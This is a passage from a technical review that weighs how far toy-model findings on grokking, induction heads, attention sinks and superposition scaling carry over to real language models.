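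Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. A hidden unit with frequency w adds cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number and cos(wb + φ₂) for the second, where φ₁ and φ₂ are random offsets. Squaring the sum produces, among other terms,

2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The output layer multiplies this by cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) for each possible answer c and adds up the results from all the units. The offsets cancel only in the part that depends on a + b − c, so the waves reinforce each other at the right answer. The other terms keep random offsets and average out. Gromov reports that gradient descent finds nearly these weights. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of network in *Why Do You Grok?* and report that they did not find this.

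Mohamadi and colleagues explain why such a network fails at first. Early in training, its weights move so little that it acts as a kernel method, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, so these features suit the true table no better than a relabelled one. For a version of the task in which the network classifies whether a + b = c, they prove that a network acting as a kernel method has an expected squared error at least half that of always answering zero, unless it is trained on some constant fraction of all possible examples. Once the features change, a network with small weights can generalise from a share of the data that shrinks as the modulus grows. In their experiments, the features hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and starting from smaller weights could remove the delay entirely.

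The symmetry in this argument comes from arbitrary symbols and equally likely examples. Replacing one-hot vectors with randomly initialised learned embeddings would preserve it, because random initialisation doesn't distinguish between symbols either. Training on text breaks the symmetry because tokens differ in frequency and in the words around them. The proof therefore explains the delay in the toy task but does not imply one for language.

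AlquBoj et al. (2025) conclude in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* that embeddings are central to the delay. They trained a simple feed-forward network on modular addition, with and without an embedding layer. The network with the layer fitted the training data first and generalised later, while the accuracy of the network without it rose on new sums and training data together.

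However, the network without embeddings did not receive one-hot vectors. It received the two numbers, along with codes for the operation and the equals sign, so the input already showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6. A random embedding doesn't provide this ordering. The same network never generalised on modular multiplication, which is equivalent to addition when the symbols are arbitrary. Modulo 7, for instance, multiplying 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) gives 5 (3⁵), so the exponents add. Numerical order helps with addition but not with multiplication, and this seems to explain the result better than an extra layer does, since Gromov's network grokked without one.

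AlquBoj and colleagues ran other experiments on how embeddings learn. Weight decay shrinks a token's vector even in batches that lack the token and so give it no gradient. Spreading the tokens evenly over the training set sped up generalisation when batches were small. With a skewed choice of examples, the network fitted the examples but generalised poorly. This resembles the slow learning of rare words in language models. Raising the embeddings' learning rate tenfold shortened the delay on all four tasks. At the network's embedding width of 128, Hayou and Liu's √d rule gives a factor of about 11, but they reached the rule by a different argument and the agreement may be a coincidence.

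Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, made the more direct comparison. They gave a feed-forward network a quarter of the pairs modulo 113 and changed only how it received the numbers:

| Input | What the vectors contain | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | nothing about the numbers | delayed |
| OpenAI text embeddings | general information about numbers | delayed |
| Binary digits | the order of the numbers | gradual, without the long delay |
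| Sines and cosines | the structure of the task | together with the training data |

The text embeddings come from a model trained on language, yet they delayed generalisation just as one-hot vectors did. The delay here depends on whether the vectors already contain the structure that the task requires. If these embeddings have the decimal periods found in language models, those periods would help little with arithmetic modulo 113.

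Starting from learned embeddings can also remove the delay. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller network until it generalised partially, then used its embeddings to initialise a larger one, which generalised almost at once. This is consistent with earlier work. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) found that networks generalise when structure appears in their embeddings. Unlike Mohamadi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues still saw a delay after tuning the size of the initial weights, so it is still unclear how far initialisation alone can explain grokking.

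### Training only the embedding and output layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much of a toy algorithm the embeddings can hold. They froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values and trained only the embedding and output layers.

| Task | Width 1,024, middle frozen | Width 16, middle frozen | Width 16, fully trained |
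|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Associative recall | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random transformers solved every task. For modular addition, they arranged the numbers in circles, and two measures designed to distinguish the clock method from the pizza method suggested that they used the clock method. Training only the input embeddings gave 1.2 per cent accuracy on new sums, and training only the output layer gave 0.4 per cent.

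A model can therefore implement a toy algorithm largely in how it encodes its symbols and reads out the answer. A wide random network already performs many computations, and training its embedding and output layers can select the useful ones. Experiments that fix the embeddings as one-hot vectors rule out this solution, so the middle layers have to learn more. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained transformers work the same way.

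Language modelling depends much more on training the middle layers. On simple children's stories, the random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. It had about 10 million trainable parameters, but a fully trained model with 0.7 million did about as well. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together. In a test of memorising arbitrary answers to pairs of numbers, a random transformer got 5 per cent right and a fully trained one got 81 per cent.

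Zhong and Andreas attribute the contrast to how many directions a task needs in the model's internal space. The toy tasks need only a few, which a wide random network can supply. When they used random transformers of width 512 to imitate other small networks, the error rose sharply as the target network's width increased from 12 to 32. Success with frozen middle layers on a toy task is therefore poor evidence that frozen layers would be enough for text.

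### Two-hop reasoning

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studies grokking in a task closer to what language models do. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", for example, a model should be able to say when Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step. Wang, Yue and colleagues invented 40,000 such facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer of width 768 on them, together with some of the two-step conclusions. Each entity and each of the 200 relations had its own token. The model grokked even with these 2,200 tokens, nearly three per dimension, so grokking does not depend on having room for orthogonal embeddings.

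The model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had never answered more than 9.2 per cent of the new two-step questions correctly. It became nearly perfect on these questions after roughly 50 times as many steps.

The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-step conclusions to single facts in training. Changing the amount of data at a fixed ratio made little difference. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7 per cent before the model had finished fitting its training data. Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything stores about 314,000 items, while one that chains facts together needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the advantage of that solution grows with the ratio.

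Causal interventions support this account. The trained model's lower layers find the linking entity (Michelle), and its upper layers look up the second fact. The connection from the linking entity to the answer is weak when the model first fits its training data and strengthens during the delay. As in the modular addition model, a general solution grows gradually and takes over from memorisation, but without the circles.

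Wang and colleagues left 5 per cent of the facts out of all two-step training examples. After 2 million training steps, the model still could not combine these facts, because its upper layers store only facts that training has used as a second step. The model did generalise to left-out facts on questions that compare two entities, such as which is older, because it looks up both entities in the same layers.

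They also tested the effect of tokenisation by giving each entity a first and a last name. In the most extreme version, 100 name tokens replaced the 2,000 entity tokens. The model always generalised, but took longer with a smaller vocabulary, perhaps because it had fewer embedding parameters and had to store more in its layers.

### Whether waiting is worth it

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data with transformers that reuse their weights at different depths, so that both reasoning steps can use the same stored facts. These models do learn to combine the left-out facts. They fitted the training data after 100,000 training steps, but their answers to the hardest questions stabilised only after a million.

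Adding two-step examples that used each left-out fact in both positions cut the training needed to 300,000 steps. These models appeared to reason along the same path, with the linking entity readable in their middle layers, and they handled new facts equally well. Long training therefore made up for missing examples but did not produce a better method of reasoning, so waiting for grokking wastes computation when enough examples exist.

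He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking. When the extra examples used the left-out facts only as the second step, accuracy rose late in training, as it does in grokking, but the linking entity did not appear in the middle layers. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models showed the opposite pattern, changing their mechanism late in training without a late rise in accuracy. The presence or absence of a late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to establish how a model solves a task.

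Even the properly grokked models could only partly extend their two-step reasoning to new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts without any two-step examples that used them. The properly grokked models could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second. The models with fake grokking memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. All these results come from transformers that share weights across layers, whereas most language models have separate weights in each layer. The evidence about the reasoning path is also weaker than that from Wang and colleagues' interventions, because it comes from decoding internal vectors.

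### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

A late rise in accuracy is easy to produce. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced one on images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay on algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression, which has no layers where a circuit could form. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the delay depends on the initial weights, signal strength, regularisation and the number of examples per dimension. Claims about grokking in language models therefore need evidence about the mechanism as well as an accuracy curve.

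*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that a transformer with 162 million parameters abruptly improved at copying from earlier text after 15 billion training tokens, and links the improvement to the development of induction heads. As in the toy task, a general circuit forms. But the model was not trained repeatedly on a small dataset, so there is no sign that the circuit replaced a memorised solution.

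Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters and published pretraining checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, and measured generalisation on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. They grouped passages and test questions by when the model mastered them, then paired similar groups. They found that success on the questions came some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, but there was no single late jump in generalisation.

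These curves are weak evidence of grokking. Grouping questions by the step at which the model starts to answer them correctly guarantees a sharp rise in each group. A low loss on a passage also doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorised it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can fall before the model has trained on the passage. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and similar passages took more similar routes over time. That is consistent with a shift towards shared methods, but Li and colleagues did not alter the routes to test whether they cause the improvement.

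Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone. They tested grammar directly in models with 35 to 130 million parameters during the first 2,000 steps of training on web text. Each question has two nearly identical sentences, such as one with "the cats sleep" and one with "the cats sleeps", and tests which one the model gives a higher probability. They separated questions whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not.

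On five kinds of grammar question, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on seen phrases before unseen ones. Random divisions of the same questions rarely produced such a lag. However, phrases found in the training text tend to contain more common words, so they may be easier even without having been seen, and the random divisions do not rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues dropped a sixth kind of question because it showed no lag.

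The checkpoints run from step 100 to step 2,000, so the second group can have taken at most 20 times as long as the first, compared with 1,000 times in Power and colleagues' example. The models' internal representation of grammar changed over the same period, and attention to the relevant earlier word increased in a few heads. But these are correlations, and 80 per cent on seen phrases is far from the complete fit that comes before grokking in the toy task. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, which seems right because the events occur in the same order but there is no evidence that a general method displaced a memorised one.

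## Induction heads: copying in small models and in language models

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in transformers with only two attention layers. These heads copy earlier text using the same two-layer circuit that lets a transformer solve the recall tasks. Researchers have since looked for this circuit in models with billions of parameters and tested how much of those models' behaviour it explains.

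### The circuit on five tokens

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Take the sequence "tea king seven rain tea", after which an induction head should predict "king". A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, and copies that token's identity across as a label:

| Position | Token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | none |
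| 2 | king | tea |
| 3 | seven | king |
| 4 | rain | seven |
| 5 | tea | rain |

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the labels. At position 5 the current token is "tea", which matches the label at position 2. The head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the score of "king".

One ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because without the label, nothing at position 2 shows that "tea" came before "king". With two layers, the rule works for any pair of tokens. As in the CountAttend method, the softmax limits the harm from overlapping vectors, so the circuit can work with d smaller than V.

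Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has one based on positions. At the second "tea", an earlier head attends to the first "tea" and copies its position, 1. The induction head then attends to the next position, 2.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, from one-layer transformers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The small models learned from ordinary text and had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a width of 768. That is 85 tokens per dimension, more than in gpt-oss, so induction heads can form without orthogonal token embeddings. It was harder to determine whether they matter as much in large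 models as in small ones.

They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period.

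The models' predictions changed in ways consistent with copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing repeated occurrences of "Dursley", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each position's key, the vector that attention matches against other positions' queries, include the previous token's key. This gives each position information about the previous token without an extra layer. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

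They also switched off individual heads in the small models. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such experiments for the larger models, and at most 15 snapshots of each model's training. Their own rating of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
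|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The main alternative Olsson and colleagues considered is that large models learn to combine heads across layers at this point in training. Many other circuits would then appear together with induction heads, and could also be partly responsible for in-context learning.

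Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model was translating. It met the definition of an induction head on random tokens, but its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

### How a toy model learns the circuit

*Birth of a Transformer* studies how the circuit forms during training, using a vocabulary of 65 characters. Most characters follow one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare. But in each sequence, a few trigger characters are each always followed by a particular character chosen for that sequence, so the model has to learn those pairs from context. A two-layer transformer predicted the chosen characters with at least 95 per cent accuracy after their first appearance, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

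Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model to follow each matrix separately. They fixed the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. A width of 128 leaves room for 65 orthogonal vectors, one for each character, and the random vectors were nearly orthogonal. The circuit then needs three associative memories of the kind described in the capacity proofs. The first attention layer links each position to the one before it, the second links each token to its label, and an output matrix links each copied token to its score.

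When all the layers were trained together, the model learned the general character frequencies first and the copying circuit more slowly. Within the circuit, the output matrix learned first. It could learn its associations while attention was still spread evenly, but the attention layers learned nothing useful when the output matrix was frozen.

This order makes sense because the right token is always in the context once a trigger has appeared before. Even an average over the whole context therefore contains more of the right token than chance, so the output matrix can learn to raise the scores of tokens it receives. Attending more to the right token then lowers the loss, so the second attention layer can learn to do that, and the first layer learns last. Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps in this order are enough in a simplified setting.

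Im and colleagues count partly frozen weights among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier theory, although the output matrix also develops before attention in their own analysis. Bietti and colleagues also trained a version with learned embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalisation, and it behaved similarly. With four heads per layer, the induction behaviour was spread over several heads, which made it harder to tell what each matrix had learned. Researchers would face the same difficulty in a language model.

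The induction head responded only to the trigger characters when they were the same in every sequence, but to every repeated character when the triggers varied. A toy task can thus produce a head that looks like a general copying mechanism but works for only a few symbols, much as Li and Webb's models with small vocabularies learned facts about particular tokens.

Researchers still study induction circuits with very small vocabularies. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses 32 tokens and a three-layer transformer in which three induction circuits compete. It examines how the initial weights affect which one wins. The transformer's width is 256, or 32 doubled once per layer, so that every circuit fits exactly. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the same rule would require a width of about 402,000. Language models are much narrower than that, so a toy result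 about which circuit wins may not apply to them.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Later studies ran some of the interventions that Olsson and colleagues lacked for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence that language models rely on induction heads when the task resembles the toy one.

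In ordinary text, a model can copy more than individual tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found separate heads for copying whole words. They call these concept induction heads.

To find them, they used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They placed the word after some random tokens and then repeated the sequence up to the word's first token. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with unrelated tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the word begins again, and inserted it into the second. If this raised the probability of "ax", which comes two tokens later, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. They identified token induction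 heads with a similar test on the next random token.

The two groups of heads had few members in common. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store its meaning. Removing each group had different effects in Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
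|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | largely unaffected | much worse |

Without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. Llama 3 8B, for example, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression that does the same thing. The effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

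A toy task with arbitrary symbols cannot show this division between copying a token and copying its meaning, because each symbol is a single token with no meaning beyond its identity. Feucht and colleagues found a weaker version of the division for single-token words, so word length alone doesn't explain it. Llama-3 70B also has a variant called symbolic induction heads, which match roles instead of tokens.

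### Induction heads and few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and a new case to solve. If the answer does not appear in the prompt, copying is not enough. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task. Adding this representation to a model's internal vectors can make the model do the task without examples.

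To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "Greece" might be paired with "Cairo". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts whose answers were correct, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors, and in seven models none did. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

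When Yin and Steinhardt switched off the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell. But in models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads on lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads still lowered accuracy sharply when they left the top induction heads on. The drop in the first experiment seems to have come mostly from heads that acted as both induction and function-vector heads.

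The difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, so a study of small models alone would have overestimated the role of induction heads in few-shot learning. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, also favours copying. In models with more than 345 million parameters, switching off induction heads affected this measure more than switching off function-vector heads did.

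Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging copying during training. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already in the context. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the training text, which helps explain why language models normally learn induction so early.

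| | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever attended strongly to the token to copy | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model was much worse at copying but learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time, and without the sudden change in loss. It also developed function-vector heads. A control model that left out the same number of tokens at random still copied well, so fewer training signals did not cause the poor copying.

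The result weakens the idea that a burst of induction heads must come before few-shot learning. Some copying remained, so it doesn't show that few-shot learning can happen without induction. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each. A further comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

By this report's criteria for transfer, copying carries over from small models to language models as a behaviour, and its mechanism also carries over for nonsense tokens. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning does not hold for few-shot tasks in larger models.

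### Where simple predictions are stored

The toy model in *Birth of a Transformer* had to learn ordinary character frequencies as well as copying. With its embeddings frozen, it stored these frequencies in the feed-forward layer. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the equivalent in language models with up to a billion parameters. They searched for the smallest set of weights that could still predict the next token from the current token alone, with all other weights set to zero.

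About 10 million weights were enough at every model size. For each of the eight models, the best subnetwork's loss on individual tokens had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the loss of a table of token pairs. Most of the weights were in the feed-forward layers, with the largest share in the first. In this respect, the toy model and language models divide computation among their parts in a similar way.

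The count of 10 million excludes the embedding and output matrices, which Chang and Bergen left intact. In the smallest GPT-2, the single matrix that serves as both has about 39 million entries alone. To see how much such matrices contribute, Chang and Bergen put trained ones into models whose other weights were random. They could then find subnetworks that predicted token pairs well just by choosing which random weights to keep. This sometimes worked with random embeddings too, but trained ones made it easier.

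This suggests that trained embeddings store much of a language model's simplest next-token knowledge, which fits Elhage and colleagues' point that a model with no layers can approximate a table of token pairs. A toy model with frozen random embeddings has to store all of that knowledge elsewhere. The two kinds of model are more similar in the order in which they learn. Chang and Bergen cite earlier studies in which language models, like the toy model, make predictions close to simple pair frequencies early in training and then move away from them.

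### A toy prediction about idle attention heads

Copying tasks have also helped explain why, in many of a language model's attention heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, even when that token only marks the beginning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer with one head and a vocabulary of 64 tokens.

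In their task, most characters follow one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, and the three most common ones ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. The character after a trigger repeats the character before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". The feed-forward layer learned the ordinary frequencies, and the attention head learned to copy after triggers.

The head is useless after non-trigger characters, but the softmax still forces its attention weights to add up to 1. The model learns to send this attention to the opening marker and to make the marker's value vector, the information that the head copies from it, very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the prediction. Guo and colleagues call the head dormant on ordinary characters and active on triggers. The two changes reinforce each other, because a small value vector makes attending to the marker harmless, and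 more attention to the marker increases the pressure to shrink its value vector.

For a simplified version of the model, they derived how the attention score α of the marker grows during training. As α rises, the attention left for other tokens shrinks in proportion to e^(−α), and the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−2α). Growth at that rate gives

α ≈ ½ ln t,

where t is the training time. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps should therefore add about 1.15. The score in the one-layer transformer did grow roughly logarithmically over that range, but then sped up before levelling off.

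Guo and colleagues checked four properties in language models, using the published training checkpoints of OLMo 7B to follow how they developed:

| Property of the opening marker | Toy model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score grows logarithmically | yes | inconclusive |
| Value vector shrinks steadily | yes | yes |
| Internal vector grows linearly | yes, with three or more layers | yes |
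| Ordinary tokens give it nearly equal scores | yes | yes |

Reproducing attention sinks explained a fact that was already known. The nearly equal scores are better evidence for transfer, because nobody had reported them in language models before. Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2 7B that was active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text, which matches the proposed mechanism.

Another part of the theory depends on how the small model is built. There, the marker's value vector has one entry per vocabulary token, and training removes the differences between the entries. The equal entries that remain add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the prediction. If the vector starts out random, removing the differences shrinks it by a factor of about √V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 8 for 64 tokens. In a language model, the value vector passes through a space of only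 d dimensions, so this factor may not apply.

The theory also predicts that sinks will disappear without the softmax. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU removed them from the toy model. Guo and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gu and colleagues, who prevented sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid.

### When a simple description stops matching the model

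Calling a component an induction head describes a complicated computation as a simple rule. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a simplification can match a model on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones.

They trained two-layer transformers of width 32 on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the models had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The models predicted closing brackets almost perfectly even when the pattern of opening and closing brackets was new, and with about 75 per cent accuracy when the nesting was deeper than in training.

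Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model by keeping only the four most important dimensions of the second layer's query and key vectors, which determine where that layer attends. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns the two often disagreed, so the simplified model underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The second layer gives almost all its attention to one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues replaced its attention with an all-or-nothing choice of the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it overstated how well the original handles deep nesting.

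Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code. As with brackets, simplified versions of the models were less faithful on other programming languages than on Java. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that require a precise rule, the kind of behaviour that researchers usually study with toy tasks.

Researchers can make the same error with induction heads, because they often identify these heads by where they attend on repeated random tokens. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads that best fitted this attention pattern in their ordinary billion-parameter model. Two of them lowered the score of the token they attended to, which is the opposite of copying.

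## Superposition: a toy model's scaling law tested on language models

Few of the toy results so far have predicted a number that researchers could check in large language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, predict how loss changes with a model's width, d. In their toy model, loss falls in proportion to 1/d when the model stores all its features in overlapping directions, and they find nearly the same rate in language models.

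### Two features in one dimension

The toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and a zero means that the feature is absent. The network has to reproduce the list after squeezing it into d dimensions, with d smaller than n. It multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get d numbers, multiplies these by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

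x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the vector of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x.

Suppose there are two features, one dimension and no bias. The network can represent feature 1 with the vector 1 and feature 2 with the vector −1. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 0.6, the hidden value is 0.6. Multiplying this by each feature's vector gives 0.6 for feature 1 and −0.6 for feature 2. The ReLU replaces the −0.6 with 0, so the output matches the input exactly. The network also reproduces feature 2 exactly when it appears alone. If both are present with strength 0.6, they cancel, and the network outputs two zeros.

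Sharing a dimension helps when the features are rare. If each is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on 0.01 per cent. Ignoring feature 2 would cause errors on 100 times as many inputs as sharing does. If both features are always present, the network does better to keep one and drop the other. Without the ReLU, the −0.6 would remain as an error every time, and the best network would never store more features than it has dimensions.

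The researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues gave the features unequal frequencies, like those of words. In most of their experiments, the i-th most common feature is present with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and an average of one feature is present at a time. A higher α makes the frequencies more uneven. They trained some models with 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100, and others with 10,240 features and widths of 8 to 1,024.

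Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features a model stores. Under ordinary weight decay, the vectors of rare features shrink to zero, but common features keep theirs because shrinking them would raise the loss sharply. The model stores roughly the d most common features in nearly orthogonal directions and does not store the rest, which is called weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, they replaced the decay with a term that pulls every vector towards length one, so none can disappear. The model then stores all the features, and their vectors have to overlap.

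Under weak superposition, nearly all the error comes from the ignored features, so the loss is proportional to the sum of their frequencies. When α is above 1 and n is much larger than d, the sum of 1/i^α over all i beyond d is roughly proportional to d^(1−α), so the loss falls as a power law in the width d, with exponent α − 1. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 per cent.

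Under strong superposition, the error comes from overlaps between feature vectors, measured by their dot products. If only feature j is present, output i receives a false signal equal to its overlap with j, which adds an error of about the square of that overlap. For random vectors of length one, the average squared overlap is 1/d. If the axes are chosen so that one vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the other vector's first entry. That vector's d squared entries add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. Arranging the vectors carefully barely improves on this when n is much larger than d, because the Welch bound keeps the average squared overlap close to 1/d. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss.

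| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Features stored | roughly the d most common | all |
| Main source of loss | ignored features | overlaps |
| Exponent of the loss | α − 1, for α above 1 | about 1, for α up to 1.5 |
| If frequencies follow no power law | loss follows none either | exponent still about 1 |

In the larger toy models with strong superposition, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. These models also had lower losses than those with weak superposition.

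The 1/d rule has limits even in the toy model. At most about d²/2 vectors can all overlap equally at the Welch bound, and when there are more features, the model crowds the rarest ones together. Liu and colleagues observed that the exponent rose to about 2(α − 1) when α was above 1.5, but they could not derive this pattern.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found another limit to the 1/d law. They used 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present at once. Narrow models left out many features, and their loss fell slowly as the width grew. Loss followed the 1/d law only above a critical width that grows as k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number present. Here, k ln(n/k) is about 265, which gives the critical width up to a constant factor. Even the narrow models stored more features than they had dimensions, so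 superposition alone does not guarantee the 1/d law.

### The test on four model families

To apply the law to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output layer. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. None of the token vectors had shrunk to zero, so by the toy model's standard all these models are in strong superposition.

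They did not establish why language models end up in this state even though their training has no term that keeps the vectors long, but suggest that the softmax may be responsible. A token with a zero vector would get a score of zero in every context, so the model could not give it a negative score where it is unlikely. Language models also have enough dimensions to keep the overlaps between vectors small. In the largest GPT-2, d²/2 is 1.28 million, far more than its 50,257 tokens.

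Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1. For that α, the toy model predicts that under strong superposition loss is inversely proportional to width, an exponent of 1. Under weak superposition, extra width would help much less. If the largest GPT-2 used each of its 1,600 dimensions for one of the 1,600 most common tokens and ignored the rest, the ignored tokens would make up about 30 per cent of a text that followed Zipf's law exactly. Doubling the width would reduce this only to 24 per cent.

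Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/d^a + L₀.

The fit used the same C and a for all models, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ covers loss that does not depend on model size, such as uncertainty about which word a writer will choose next. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. With that exponent, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50 per cent under an exact 1/d law.

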